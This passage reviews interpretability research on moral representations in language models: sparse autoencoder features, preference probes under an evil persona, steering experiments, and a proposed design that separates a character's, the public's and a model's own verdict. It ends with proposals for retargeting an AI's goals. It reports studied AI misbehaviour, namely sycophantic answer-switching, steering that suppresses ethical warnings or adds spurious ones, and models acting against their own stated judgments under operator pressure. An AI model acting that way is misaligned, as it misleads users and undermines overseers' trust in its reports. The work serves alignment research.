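The sparse autoencoder features that looked moral were much less useful. Section 1 described 91 of them, in a small Llama model, that responded mostly to the word "morally". When phrases about other standards, such as etiquette, ended in that word, they activated these features about 72% as strongly as moral phrases did.

The new pairs gave the same result for features from all 14 autoencoders. "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" isn't a sensible start to a sentence, but phrases like it activated the features 70 to 99% as strongly as moral phrases did. Liga and colleagues also tried other words with the moral phrases:

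| End of the prompt | Activation compared with "is morally" |
|---|---|
| "is ethically" | 79% |
| "is socially" | 50% |
| "is logically" | 31% |
| "is", with "Morally speaking" at the start | 18% |
| "is" | 16% |

These are medians for the ten autoencoders from deeper layers. Moving "morally" to the start of the sentence reduced the features' activations at the end to almost zero, even though the prompt still required a moral judgment. The features seem to respond to the word at the position where the researcher measures them.

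If the features respond to the word "morally" itself, they should also be active inside a quotation. Suppose the story includes the line 'His uncle said, "Reading it was morally fine."' The model processes the same word there as it would if the narrator were speaking, so the features should respond at "morally" whether or not the narrator agrees. They should also respond to the word in "If reading a diary is morally wrong". Liga and colleagues didn't test quotations or "if" clauses, so this is a prediction. Quotation marks could change the activations enough to suppress the features, although nothing in the results suggests it.

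The "Morally speaking" result also suggests that the activation will be mostly gone by the end of the uncle's sentence. If so, a researcher who averaged over the whole story would count his words as moral content, while one who looked only at the last token would miss them.

Some features do not follow the word. Liga and colleagues also picked features that distinguished moral phrases from other judgments with the same ending, and in 11 of the 14 autoencoders these responded clearly more strongly to moral content. In four of ten autoencoders, a similar search on the new pairs found features whose removal weakened moral preferences by 5 to 10%. The autoencoders also captured the difference between the better and worse versions of a phrase poorly, so the models may contain moral representations that these features miss.

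### Whose verdict completes the sentence?

Neither the study's prompt templates nor the paper's example phrases attribute the judgment to anyone. The closest wording is "is considered", which suggests popular opinion, but it appears only in eight early control prompts about things and situations. We therefore can't tell from the study whether the heads that help a model call an act wrong also help it report that the uncle calls it wrong. They may well do both, since they contribute to many kinds of judgment, but this is untested.

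By Section 1's definition, the completions are not quite the model's own assessment either. Half of the models were instruction-tuned, but the researchers gave them plain text without the chat format, so no user was asking the assistant anything. A model that continues "Mocking a crying child is morally" with "wrong" is predicting how an unidentified writer would finish the sentence. The writer, the public and the assistant would presumably all give the same verdict on pairs where raters agree so strongly about which version is better.

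### From choices to a preference direction

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied the assistant more directly, through its choices in a chat. They showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and had each model choose one to do. The 6,000 tasks included ordinary chat requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests, such as asking how to bribe employees to leak secrets.

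The researchers converted these choices into a utility for each task, a number that says how much the model favours it. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the appeal of task *i* as varying from one choice to the next around an average *μ*ᵢ with a spread *σ*ᵢ. Whichever task appeals more at that moment wins, so

P(*i* beats *j*) = Φ((*μ*ᵢ − *μ*ⱼ) / √(*σ*ᵢ² + *σ*ⱼ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the denominator is 1, a task with a lead of one unit wins 84% of the time, and a task with a lead of two units wins 98%. Fitting means finding the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Only differences matter, since adding 10 to every utility would leave all the probabilities unchanged.

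Next, they trained a regression probe to predict a task's utility from the activations *x* at the token that ends the user's message. The prediction is *w · x* + *b*, where *w* is the preference direction. On tasks the probe hadn't seen, its predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. On topics left out of the training data, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

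The choice appears to form in stages. In Gemma, steering the tokens of the two tasks worked best at layers 17 to 26. In slightly later layers, the decision seems to be available at the last token of the user's message. Copying that token's activations from a prompt with the same tasks in the opposite order flipped more than half of the choices at layers 28 to 34. In a smaller test, 31% of choices flipped even when one prompt's tasks were unrelated to the other's. Part of the effect therefore came from copying the position of the chosen task, and the rest depended on which tasks were in the prompt.

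### Evaluative or descriptive?

Gilg and colleagues call a representation descriptive if it encodes a property such as whether an ice cream is cold. They call it evaluative if it encodes how favourable something is to the model in its current context, such as whether the ice cream is good. A probe's high accuracy alone isn't enough to establish which kind it has found. If the assistant likes mathematics problems, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices quite well without representing any liking.

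The obvious control, predicting the same utilities from a text encoder (a separate network that turns text into vectors), did worse than the probes on the models' own activations. A more convincing test keeps the task fixed and changes the preference with an instruction such as "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese". The resulting change in the probe's score for cheese-related tasks correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices.

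But "you hate cheese" also describes an attitude, so the probe could be tracking an attitude that the prompt attributes to a character, much as a moral probe might track the uncle's. Prompts with conflicting preferences provide weak evidence against this. If the model is told that it hates cheese and loves mathematics, the prompt doesn't settle how much it should like a mathematics problem about cheese. The probe's scores still correlated with the model's choices at 0.88, which suggests that the direction reflects how the model weighs the two preferences and not just the attitudes stated in the prompt.

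### What happens under an evil persona

Gilg and colleagues then told the model to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. They paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, put a reply that fulfilled each request into the conversation, and took the probe's score at the end of the reply. The table gives the average score for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones in Gemma:

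| Persona | Probe on Gemma's activations | Probe on the text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | −4.52 | −3.23 |
| Evil | +1.15 | −1.01 |

With the assistant, the probe scored the harmful conversations much lower. With the evil persona, it scored them higher, but the encoder's probe scores didn't reverse. A third persona, Aura, believes it has inner experiences but doesn't enjoy cruelty. It narrowed the gap without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

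The gap reversed cleanly only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message in Gemma, and at both positions in Qwen, it shrank towards zero without crossing it. The encoder is also an imperfect control. It reversed on true and false statements when the prompt required lies, so it can pick up some effects of a persona. A better encoder might also have captured that this character wants harmful replies.

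The researchers next applied the assistant's probe to the activations of six other personas, including a slacker and a mathematician. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146. If the probe had predicted only what the assistant likes, its predictions should have correlated with the evil persona's utilities at about the same level, but they correlated at +0.243. In all 42 combinations of training on one persona and testing on another, the probe did better than the similarity between the two personas' preferences would suggest.

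Still, a correlation of 0.243 explains only about 6% of the variation. The direction only partly follows the persona the model is playing. When Gilg and colleagues trained on one of the six personas and tested on another, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the preferences of the persona they had trained on, and 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing.

### Steering the preferences

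In Gemma, adding the assistant's preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from the other's almost completely controlled which task the model chose. The chance of picking a task rose from about 1% to 99% across the steering range, and from about 5% to 95% on average for the other six personas. Steering could also make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction doesn't simply increase obedience to the persona prompt.

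On open-ended questions, the effect of steering depended on the persona. Steering raised the evil persona's rating for evil from 3.14 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed at about 1. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the direction can amplify whichever persona is active.

One of their examples makes this harder to interpret, because it isn't always obvious which persona counts as active. When they asked the evil persona what makes a meaningful life, the unsteered model refused to play a sadist and recommended empathy and growth. Steering made it praise betrayal and suffering instead. The unsteered answer seems to have come from the assistant persona, so the steering brought out the character in the prompt and suppressed the assistant persona.

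The experiment closest to moral judgment used long business prompts with an ethical problem buried in them, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Adding the direction to the passage about the tip suppressed the warning Gemma would otherwise have given. Subtracting it from the matching passage in harmless versions made Gemma warn about nonexistent problems 49% of the time, compared with 2% when it was subtracted from an unrelated passage and never without steering.

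A direction fitted to task choices can change whether a model objects to something on ethical grounds. This fits Liga and colleagues' finding that moral and other evaluations use many of the same internal mechanisms, though nobody has checked whether the two studies' directions are similar.

Removing the preference direction from Gemma left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the direction isn't the only basis for them. In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, steering moved choices by about 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Although the Qwen test used just ten pairs of tasks, it is another case in which information was easy to read from the activations but gave little control over behaviour.

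### Preferring a task is not judging it

Task preference and moral judgment overlap in the assistant, whose least favourite tasks include planning bribery and selling fake cures. Other characters avoid tasks that they don't consider wrong. For example, the mathematician avoids writing romantic comedies and the slacker avoids long proofs. A task can have a low utility because it is boring, takes effort or triggers a trained habit of refusing.

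A character can also want to do what it considers wrong. The evil persona's prompt includes the line "You have no redeeming qualities and you know it." If someone asked Damien whether sabotage was wrong, he might agree and add that this was why he enjoyed it. The reversal from −4.52 to +1.15 would then show a change in what the character wants, not in its moral verdict. Hare would probably doubt that such a character sincerely condemned sabotage, since he tied sincere assent to action. Other philosophers think a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no reluctance to do it.

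The same gap could arise with Owen's diary. An assistant might readily write a comic scene in which the uncle defends reading it, and still tell Owen that the uncle was wrong to read it. A probe for task preference would correctly give the scene a high score.

### Is there a verdict behind the character?

The findings on personas bear on a dispute about what "the model's own assessment" refers to. On one view, it is the verdict of the default assistant, which answers when a prompt names no character. The assistant's preferences are stable in at least one respect, since adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt gave utilities that correlated at 0.975 with those from the bare prompt.

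The assistant also seems to persist when the model plays another role. It answered for Damien in the unsteered example about a meaningful life, and its preferences may have influenced the user's words in the coin-flip experiment from Section 1.

A model's verdict can change with a line of prompt text, which might suggest that the verdict isn't really its own. But people's behaviour also changes with their surroundings. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) compares the assumption that models have stable moral values with a long debate about whether people do. In the experiments it cites, the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so. That doesn't prove that they had no values. But an instruction to become a sadist is a much bigger change than a pleasant smell, and few people could follow it as readily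 as a model does.

The opposing view is that a model has no assessment apart from the character it is playing. The evil persona's effect on the preference direction supports this view, as does the questionnaire study from Section 1, which concerns moral judgment directly. Costa and colleagues found that susceptibility to a change of character varied only 1.6-fold across their 15 models, while consistency in answering as the same character varied more than tenfold. A model can therefore give very stable moral ratings in one role and still change them in another.

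Gilg and colleagues also looked for signs of a single agent beneath all the personas. They took the predictions of a probe trained on one persona and tested on another, and statistically removed whatever the two personas' preferences could explain. If the assistant were that agent, the remainder should have resembled its preferences most. Instead, the remainder most resembled the mathematician's preferences, and the assistant's came second, about level with those of Aura and a power-seeking strategist.

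This is evidence against a hidden assistant, but weaker evidence against another kind of hidden agent, whose preferences might not resemble those of any of the seven personas. The test also covered only one model, and only task preferences that a linear probe could decode.

A probe does not always carry over when a model is fine-tuned to have a new character. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist, and the original assistant's probe then scored only −0.10 at predicting its utilities. But a probe from a small Llama model carried over to all eleven versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to have different characters. Someone who identifies the model with its default character can accept both results and say that the sadistic Qwen has new views of its own.

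Finding a direction for the assistant's voice wouldn't be enough to determine what the assistant considers wrong. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) computed such a direction by subtracting the average activation for neutral texts from the average for matching texts in an assistant's voice. In the OLMo-3 models, a probe detected this voice with up to about 94% accuracy, but the direction was nearly perpendicular to those for the moral foundations, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.076 in the base model and 0.085 after instruction tuning. The direction overlapped more with a broader moral subspace, which is why the paper calls it "moral-adjacent".

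Each view may be right about a different part of the model. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, the preference direction reversed on factual statements, with false ones scoring higher than true ones. In the role-play study from Section 3, however, Sturgeon and colleagues found that a character's false beliefs mostly did not score as true on a truth probe in Llama. The models and prompts differed, but both results would make sense if a model still represented what is true while its character preferred falsehoods. A model playing Damien could likewise represent sabotage as both wrong and attractive. Testing this would require measuring moral verdicts and preferences separately under the same persona, and neither study measured moral verdicts.

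## How to test which of the three a representation follows

No published experiment appears to have varied a speaker's attitude, popular opinion and a model's own verdict together while recording the model's activations. Researchers have tried most parts of such an experiment, on moral verdicts or something similar, so the design below mostly borrows their controls.

The three verdicts aren't equally easy to vary. The uncle will say whatever the researcher writes for him, so she can tell every story twice, once with his approval and once with his condemnation. She can't choose what the town or the model thinks of an act. She has to find acts on which they agree and acts on which they don't. Four kinds of act, each told twice, give all eight combinations:

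| What Owen did | Uncle says "fine" | Uncle says "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| He found the diary and put it back unread. | + + + | − + + |
| He read it out of curiosity. | + − − | − − − |
| He read it to find his missing sister, in a town where nobody may ever open another person's diary. | + − + | − − + |
| He read it out of curiosity, in a town where families keep no secrets. | + + − | − + − |

The signs show the verdicts of the uncle, the town and the model, in that order, with + for "fine" and − for "wrong". As in Section 1, the model's verdicts are guesses.

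Telling every act both ways makes the uncle's view independent of everything else about the act, much as random assignment did for Alice's opinion. The two tellings must also state the same facts. *Decoded but Unused* retold single events in different ways, but some facts appeared in only one version (Section 4). *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a safer template, which adds a sentence such as "I feel like I messed up here" to a dilemma and forbids any change to the events. Even then, a narrator's guilt is some evidence about the act, because people who feel guilty have often done something wrong. The view of an uncle with no special knowledge is weaker evidence.

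### What the town thinks

To measure popular opinion, the researcher should survey real people from the stated population, because a model can't reliably stand in for them. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) had models answer ten questions from a 2020 American election survey as simulated respondents. On most questions, GPT-4.1-mini's answers varied less than real people's and were closer to the socially desirable option. If the model's own verdicts lean the same way, simulated opinions would make *p* and *m* look more alike than they are.

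The model can only represent its estimate of what the town thinks, and that estimate may be wrong. So the researcher should ask the model, in a separate conversation, what most people in the town would say, and exclude acts where its estimate contradicts the survey. Otherwise a model that represented a mistaken estimate would look as if it didn't represent popular opinion at all.

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, asked 2,046 people and 35 models about 4,407 everyday statements. The questions were whether they agreed with a statement and whether most other people would. The models' two answers differed only about 10% of the time, mostly on sayings. For example, Claude 3 Opus rejected "Eighty percent of success is showing up" but correctly predicted that most people would accept it. The statements were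 about common sense rather than moral claims, but the results suggest that a model's own view and its estimate of everyone else's are hard to distinguish on easy material.

The answers differ more readily in moral dilemmas about loyalty. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) described somebody who witnesses a crime by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. It asked six models "Is it right to report it in that situation?", "Do people report it in that situation?" and "Do you report it in that situation?" In every model, the median share of "yes" was above 0.9 for the question about what is right, but much lower and far more varied for the question about people. The models' own decisions were closer to what they called right. However, the question about people concerns what they do, and someone may shield a brother while thinking it wrong. A survey for this test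 should therefore ask people to judge whether the act is right.

### What the model thinks

The researcher asks for the model's own assessment, as defined in Section 1, in a new conversation, and she should word the question both ways. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) pairs "They should" with "They should not" for each action, because a model that agrees with the first should disagree with the second. The model can consistently reject both if it thinks the action is optional. For Owen, the pair could be "Was it wrong to read it?" and "Was it all right to read it?" Keeping only the acts with consistent answers screens out cases where the model simply tends to say yes.

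Rewording can also change a verdict. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which compares a model's judgments with its actions, asked OLMo-3 again in different words which option was right. The model picked the same kind of option, violating or non-violating, in only 80% of scenarios. Asking about each act in several wordings, and keeping only the verdicts that most wordings produce, would remove the least stable ones.

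Models sometimes reach a different verdict when they reason before answering. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the majority of three answers with and without thinking, and found that it differed on 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. If the researcher records activations before the model has written any reasoning, they should also have the model answer the direct question immediately.

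She shouldn't swap "Did Owen do wrong?" for "Would you have read it?" either, because changing the person can change a model's answer. *ABHBench* (2026) casts models as an android facing moral decisions, including whether to shoot. When it retold one scene in the third person, Mistral Small 3.2 chose to shoot in 91.5% of runs, up from 39.0%, while six other models changed little.

All this measures *m* without the uncle. His opinion may change the model's verdict within the story, and wording it as a report probably won't prevent that. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) tested everyday inferences, such as whether wet ground means rain, in 15 model set-ups. New information moved the models' probability estimates in the expected direction by 16 to 29 points on average. Changing "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that" reduced the movement in 13 of the set-ups, but only by 2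 to 9 points.

The researcher should therefore also ask for the verdict at the end of each telling, a second measurement called *m*′. Where *m* and *m*′ differ, she can see whether a direction matches the verdict the model would give without the uncle or the one it gives after he has spoken. *Not One Belief* used a suitable procedure for short factual answers. It fitted a probe on the first turn, froze it, and tracked its output after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the frozen probe's output moved with the answer the model kept.

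### Finding acts on which they disagree

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the majority verdicts of human annotators in five moral domains. Each model agreed with people on 88 to 89% of cases. If the disagreements split evenly between the two kinds, a researcher would have to screen nearly 1,800 acts to find 100 of each of the four kinds, or 4,000 at the 95% agreement assumed in Section 2. Some of the disagreements would also be noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs.

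Contested acts are a richer source. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit with about 32 verdicts each. They compared the share of people who called an act acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. For the GPT models, the average gap was 0.25 overall and about 0.34 where people were almost evenly split.

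An evenly split act is useless for this test because there is no majority for the model to contradict. With 32 raters, the standard error of the share is about 9 percentage points, so a measured 55% majority could easily be a 45% minority in the wider population. Acts with a majority of 70 to 80% are probably better, because people clearly lean one way and a model still has a fair chance of leaning the other.

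Most of the disagreements between people and the model may also run in one direction. On the hardest dilemmas, even the best of Russo and colleagues' models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". That would produce plenty of acts that people condemn and the model rates acceptable, but few of the reverse. Acts of loyalty might provide more of the reverse cases. A model that rates reporting a brother's burglary as right may rate keeping quiet about it as wrong, even if most people would forgive the silence, though only a survey could confirm that they would.

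Contested acts differ from clear ones in other ways, such as length and subject. If all the disagreements concern family secrets and all the agreements concern theft, a difference between the two groups could come from the subject alone. The researcher can match the groups for these properties. She can also survey two towns that judge the same act differently and change only the name of the town in the story. This works only if the model has learned how the towns differ, so countries are a better choice than villages.

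### Six ways to bring in a verdict

So far the uncle has simply said "fine" or "wrong". Varying how the text presents the verdict helps to distinguish his attitude from the narrator's and from the words themselves.

| Variant | Text after the story | Main token to read |
|---|---|---|
| Direct quotation | His uncle said, "Reading it was fine." | End of the sentence, after the quotation closes |
| Report | His uncle said that reading it was fine. | End of the sentence |
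| Denial | His uncle denied that it was wrong. | End of the sentence |
| Popular opinion | Most people here think reading it was fine. | End of the sentence |
| Plain assertion | Reading it was fine. | End of the sentence |
| Direct question | Did Owen do wrong? | Last token before the model's answer |

The choice of token matters because activations at a token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "Reading it was fine, his uncle said", nothing up to "fine" shows that the claim is the uncle's, so the activations there can't represent it as his, however well the model does so later in the sentence. It helps to put the attribution first, as in "His uncle said reading it was fine", or to measure activations at the end of the sentence.

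When the uncle denies that the act was wrong, a detector of the word "wrong" should respond at that word, while a representation of his attitude should indicate approval by the end of the sentence. The researcher can separate the two with four sentences, in which the uncle says the act was fine, says it was wrong, denies it was fine, or denies it was wrong. "Fine" and "wrong" then each appear in one sentence that expresses approval and one that expresses disapproval. Denying that an act was wrong is a little weaker than calling it fine, so the effect may be smaller after "denied" but in the same direction.

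The sentences also end differently, since many models treat a full stop and a closing quotation mark as a single token, distinct from a plain full stop. One remedy is to follow every variant with the same neutral sentence, such as "Then the phone rang", and also read the activations at its last token. The uncle's view may no longer be active by then (Section 3), so a third reading is worth taking at a later mention of "his uncle".

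The activations at the last token before an answer also contain the coming "Yes" or "No". Asking "Did Owen do wrong?" half the time and "Was it all right?" the other half makes "Yes" equally common for both verdicts. Published studies use activations from different positions, so their results are hard to compare. For example, Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of a statement in the user's turn, while Schouten and colleagues used the tokens of the answer.

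The plain assertion is the only variant in the table that commits the narrator to a moral verdict. A direction that responds to it but barely to the quotation or the report probably tracks the narrator's view. Swapping Geach's verbs from Section 1, such as "pointed out" and "was under the illusion", is a further check because it changes only that view.

Changing the speaker is also informative. *BASIL* (2025), a study of predictions, used prompts that attributed a forecast to an unnamed person, attributed the same forecast to the user by writing "I", or gave no opinion. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four frontier models followed a false factual claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when the source seemed credible. The uncle should therefore not be a judge or a priest,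 unless the researcher wants to study authority.

### The regression

Let *a* be the activation along the direction under test, with the sign chosen so that higher values go with "fine". The verdicts *s*, *p* and *m* are +1 for "fine" and −1 for "wrong", as in Section 2. The researcher fits

*a* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*s* + *b*₂*p* + *b*₃*m* + *b*₁₂*sp* + *b*₁₃*sm* + *b*₂₃*pm* + *b*₁₂₃*spm* + error.

The equation has eight coefficients for eight combinations, so it can describe any pattern of averages. If each combination has the same number of examples, *b*₁ is half the difference between the average activation when the uncle approves and the average when he condemns. The coefficients *b*₂ and *b*₃ measure the same difference for the town and the model. The products capture cases where one party's verdict matters more or less depending on another's.

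| What the direction follows | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Speaker's attitude | Only *b*₁ is large, and it keeps its sign in denials |
| Popular opinion | Only *b*₂ is large |
| Model's own assessment | Only *b*₃ is large |
| Moral topic alone | All but *b*₀ are near zero, and stories with no moral content score differently |
| The word "wrong" | Activation changes with the word, even after "denied" |
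| Disapproval by anyone | All but *b*₀ are equal |
| Conflict between uncle and model | Only *b*₁₃ is large |

To test whether the representation follows the word "wrong", the researcher adds a term for whether the word appears and fits the equation to the four sentences with "said" and "denied". If she used only "said", the word and the attitude would always occur together, so no regression could separate them.

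The single shared direction mentioned in Section 2 represents disapproval by anyone. If its value is 0 when all three parties approve and −1 when at least one disapproves, then *b*₀ is −0.875 and each of the other seven coefficients is 0.125. A researcher who left out the products would see three small, equal effects and might conclude that the direction adds up three separate verdicts.

The conflict pattern is a real risk because some combinations make odd stories. Hardly anyone would condemn Owen for putting the diary back unread, so an uncle who does is surprising. Activations along a direction that responds to surprise would stand out in such cells, even if the direction didn't track anyone's verdict.

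### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has fitted a direction to predict the model's own assessment. On new acts, the direction gives these average activations (invented for this example), which do not change with popular opinion.

| | Model: fine | Model: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uncle: fine | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Uncle: wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Changing the uncle's verdict changes the activation by 2.1 − 0.5 = 1.6 when the model approves and by 1.7 − 0.1 = 1.6 when it condemns. Changing the model's verdict changes the activation by 2.1 − 1.7 = 0.4 in one row and by 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 in the other. The regression therefore gives *b*₁ = 0.8, *b*₃ = 0.2 and *b*₁₃ = 0, so the direction mostly follows the uncle's verdict.

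Testing only on ordinary stories would not reveal this. When the uncle and the model agree, the averages are 2.1 and 0.1. If the activations in each cell vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, a cut-off at 1.1 identifies the model's verdict correctly 99.4% of the time. When the two disagree, the same cut-off is right only 6.7% of the time, because it usually gives the uncle's verdict. On a dataset where they agree on 95% of acts, overall accuracy would still be 94.8%.

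The model's effect is also harder to estimate than the uncle's. Each act appears with both of the uncle's verdicts, so it serves as its own control, but the model's verdict varies only between acts. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.32 between acts and 0.24 between tellings of the same act. With 20 acts told twice, the standard error of the model's effect is 0.16, which is large relative to an effect of 0.4. More tellings of the same 20 acts could not reduce it below 0.14, but using 100 acts, each told twice, would reduce it to 0.07.

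### Safeguards

The researcher should put all tellings of an act in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the probe may learn the label for Owen's diary from one telling and recall it when tested on the other. *Decoded but Unused* held out whole dilemmas for this reason, and Gilg and colleagues also held out whole topics.

The researcher should choose the layer, the token and the direction on one set of acts, and test them on another. Liga and colleagues found that components looked more specific to morality on the pairs used to select them. Separately drawn sets can still overlap. Gilg and colleagues chose their steering layer with 50 pairs of tasks and measured its effect on another 150, but 38 of those contained a task from the first set. Liga and colleagues also wrote down what each explanation predicted before any model processed the new pairs. With seven patterns to choose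 from, it would otherwise be easy to explain almost any result after seeing it.

A text encoder can detect the uncle's opinion from the words and predict most of the other verdicts from the act, so it is a useful baseline only for acts where the town's verdict differs from the model's. If the encoder predicts the model's verdict on those acts as well as the model's own activations do, the direction may only be tracking features of the act.

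Such features are the most serious threat to *b*₃. Suppose the model condemns acts that cause distress, while the town condemns acts that break a rule. A distress detector would then produce a large *b*₃ without representing any verdict. People and models seem to judge on different grounds. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, the principles that people and models selected for questions of duty overlapped by only 0.235, even though their verdicts usually matched.

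Repeating the test under other personas can help show whether the direction is simply a distress detector, because a persona can change the verdict while the act stays the same. The researcher has to measure *m* again for each persona. If the activation follows the new verdict, the direction isn't simply a distress detector, though it may represent the verdict of whichever character is answering, not the assistant's in particular. If the persona was made by fine-tuning, an old probe may fail only because the direction has changed. In Sturgeon and colleagues' Llama model with emergent misalignment, the truth direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.58 with the original, so they trained a new probe.

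The last step is to intervene. The researcher copies activations from the version of the story where the uncle approves of what Owen did into the version where he condemns it, with the two matched token by token. She then asks the model whether Owen did wrong, whether his uncle thinks so, and whether most people in town would say so. Copying a representation of the uncle's attitude should mainly change the answer about the uncle, while steering along a direction for the model's own assessment should mainly change the answer about Owen. Some change in the other answers is reasonable, since the uncle's opinion is weak evidence about the act and a model may use its own view to guess the town's. A direction that changes all three answers equally does not distinguish the model's assessment from the uncle's or the town's.

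### The closest published experiments

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, came close to crossing attribution with direct moral judgment, but they recorded only answers, not activations. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o, two-option moral questions from ETHICS and factual questions from two standard tests. They then added a weakly, moderately or strongly worded claim that experts or most people favoured one of the options, without giving any reason. Half of the claims supported the benchmark's answer and half opposed it. They used three styles of prompt and collected 972,000 responses in total.

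On factual questions, a strong claim corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and made 31.8% of right answers wrong. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral pressure from bad. Asking the models to reason first increased both kinds of change, and telling them to judge independently reduced both.

Their conclusion depends on the models' answers being related to the benchmark's labels, and here they apparently weren't. Before any pressure, the nine models matched the moral labels only 50.3% of the time on average, and GPT-4o 48.6%, which is no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, "helpful" and "misleading" claims both simply contradict its original answer, so the two rates should be about equal even if the model has firm moral views. Other models match human majorities on nearly nine moral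 cases in ten, so something may have gone wrong when Kim and Flanigan turned the ETHICS items into two-option questions.

The data are more useful if one ignores the labels and treats the model's first answer as *m*. A strong claim that experts or most people disagreed reversed the model's moral verdict about 37% of the time, and claims about experts had the larger effect. But the prompts' claims about most people were untested, because nobody surveyed people about the disputed items.

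Sturgeon and colleagues wrote 120 statements for each combination of true or false and accepted or rejected by a historical character. This nearly crosses *s* with *m*, with truth in place of the moral verdict. But they chose beliefs that the character "or their contemporaries" would have held, so the design doesn't separate the character's view from the popular opinion of the time.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) recorded a model's answer to an exam question and then added a user's opinion. In its sycophantic examples, the user prefers a different answer, and the model switches to it. In its honest examples, the user prefers the model's original answer, so the reply matches the user's opinion in both cases. Examples in which the user disagrees and the model keeps its original answer would show whether a probe detects the model's insincerity or only the user's mistake.

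### What a direct answer leaves open

The test defines *m* by the model's direct answers, so the regression can't detect whether those answers are predictions of what people want to hear. If the model says the diary reading is wrong only because users like that answer, a direction for "what users like to hear" will have a large *b*₃.

Acts on which the model contradicts the survey rule out the simplest version, in which the model repeats the town's majority view. But the model could still be giving answers that would please other people, such as the raters who scored its answers during training. People may also want an assistant to be gentler than they are, so a second survey could ask which verdict they would like an assistant to give. The researcher could add the result to the regression as a fourth verdict.

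Another approach is to change who will see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would read their answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim shifted the answers about equally in both cases, and a separate check showed that the models could distinguish the two. This suggests that the models weren't changing their answers to please that user. But the questions were factual, and it was clear in both cases that only correctness counted. A tendency to please people, learned in training, might also persist regardless of who will read the answer.

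Removing a model's habit of deferring to users before the test could damage the measurement. When Shapira and colleagues deleted a tiny set of weights that supported this deference, the models also responded less to corrections from reliable sources. A model altered this way might respond too little to the news that Owen's sister is missing.

Questionnaire designers face the same problem with people, who tend to give the answer that makes them look good. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) makes models choose between statements that raters found equally desirable, so that neither is the obvious choice. In Owen's case, the options might be two equally respectable replies, one stressing his sister's privacy and the other his worry about her. The paper warns that desirability ratings may encode the majority's norms, in which case the control would reintroduce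 popular opinion.

Even a sincere answer might not come from moral reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. The test shows whose verdict a direction follows, but it would give the same result in either case.

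A model's choices offer some evidence independent of its answers, but a mismatch between the two isn't always insincerity. In *Principled Under Pressure*, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong in 19% of scenarios. The study selected these scenarios based on the model's actions, so the figure isn't a general rate. With the pressure to misbehave removed, the figure was still 10%, which reflects changes in wording and the model's inconsistency. An explicit order from the system's operator raised it to 58%. If a model tells Owen that reading the diary was wrong and then opens it for him, the researcher should repeat both the question and the task in several wordings before concluding that the model was insincere.

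## What happens when a mixed moral direction becomes a goal

A researcher who mistakes the uncle's approval for the model's own assessment misdescribes the model, and in a goal edit the same mistake would also change what the system does.

### Two proposals for editing a goal

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth gave the shorter proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". It has three steps:

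1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue, such as human values or the user's intention.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Rewire that process so that the concept becomes its target.

This assumes that the system's concepts resemble ours, because any capable learner would pick up the same patterns in the world. It also assumes that capable systems develop a general search process that works for many different targets. A commenter doubted the second assumption, arguing that a strong chess program relies on shortcuts tuned to winning, which would be little use if someone retargeted it to keep as many pawns as possible.

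Wentworth argued that retargeting would get a system to pursue a given target, but would not solve the problem of choosing that target. He thought the method was too fragile for a superintelligence, where aiming at "not-quite-the-right-target" would mean "game over".

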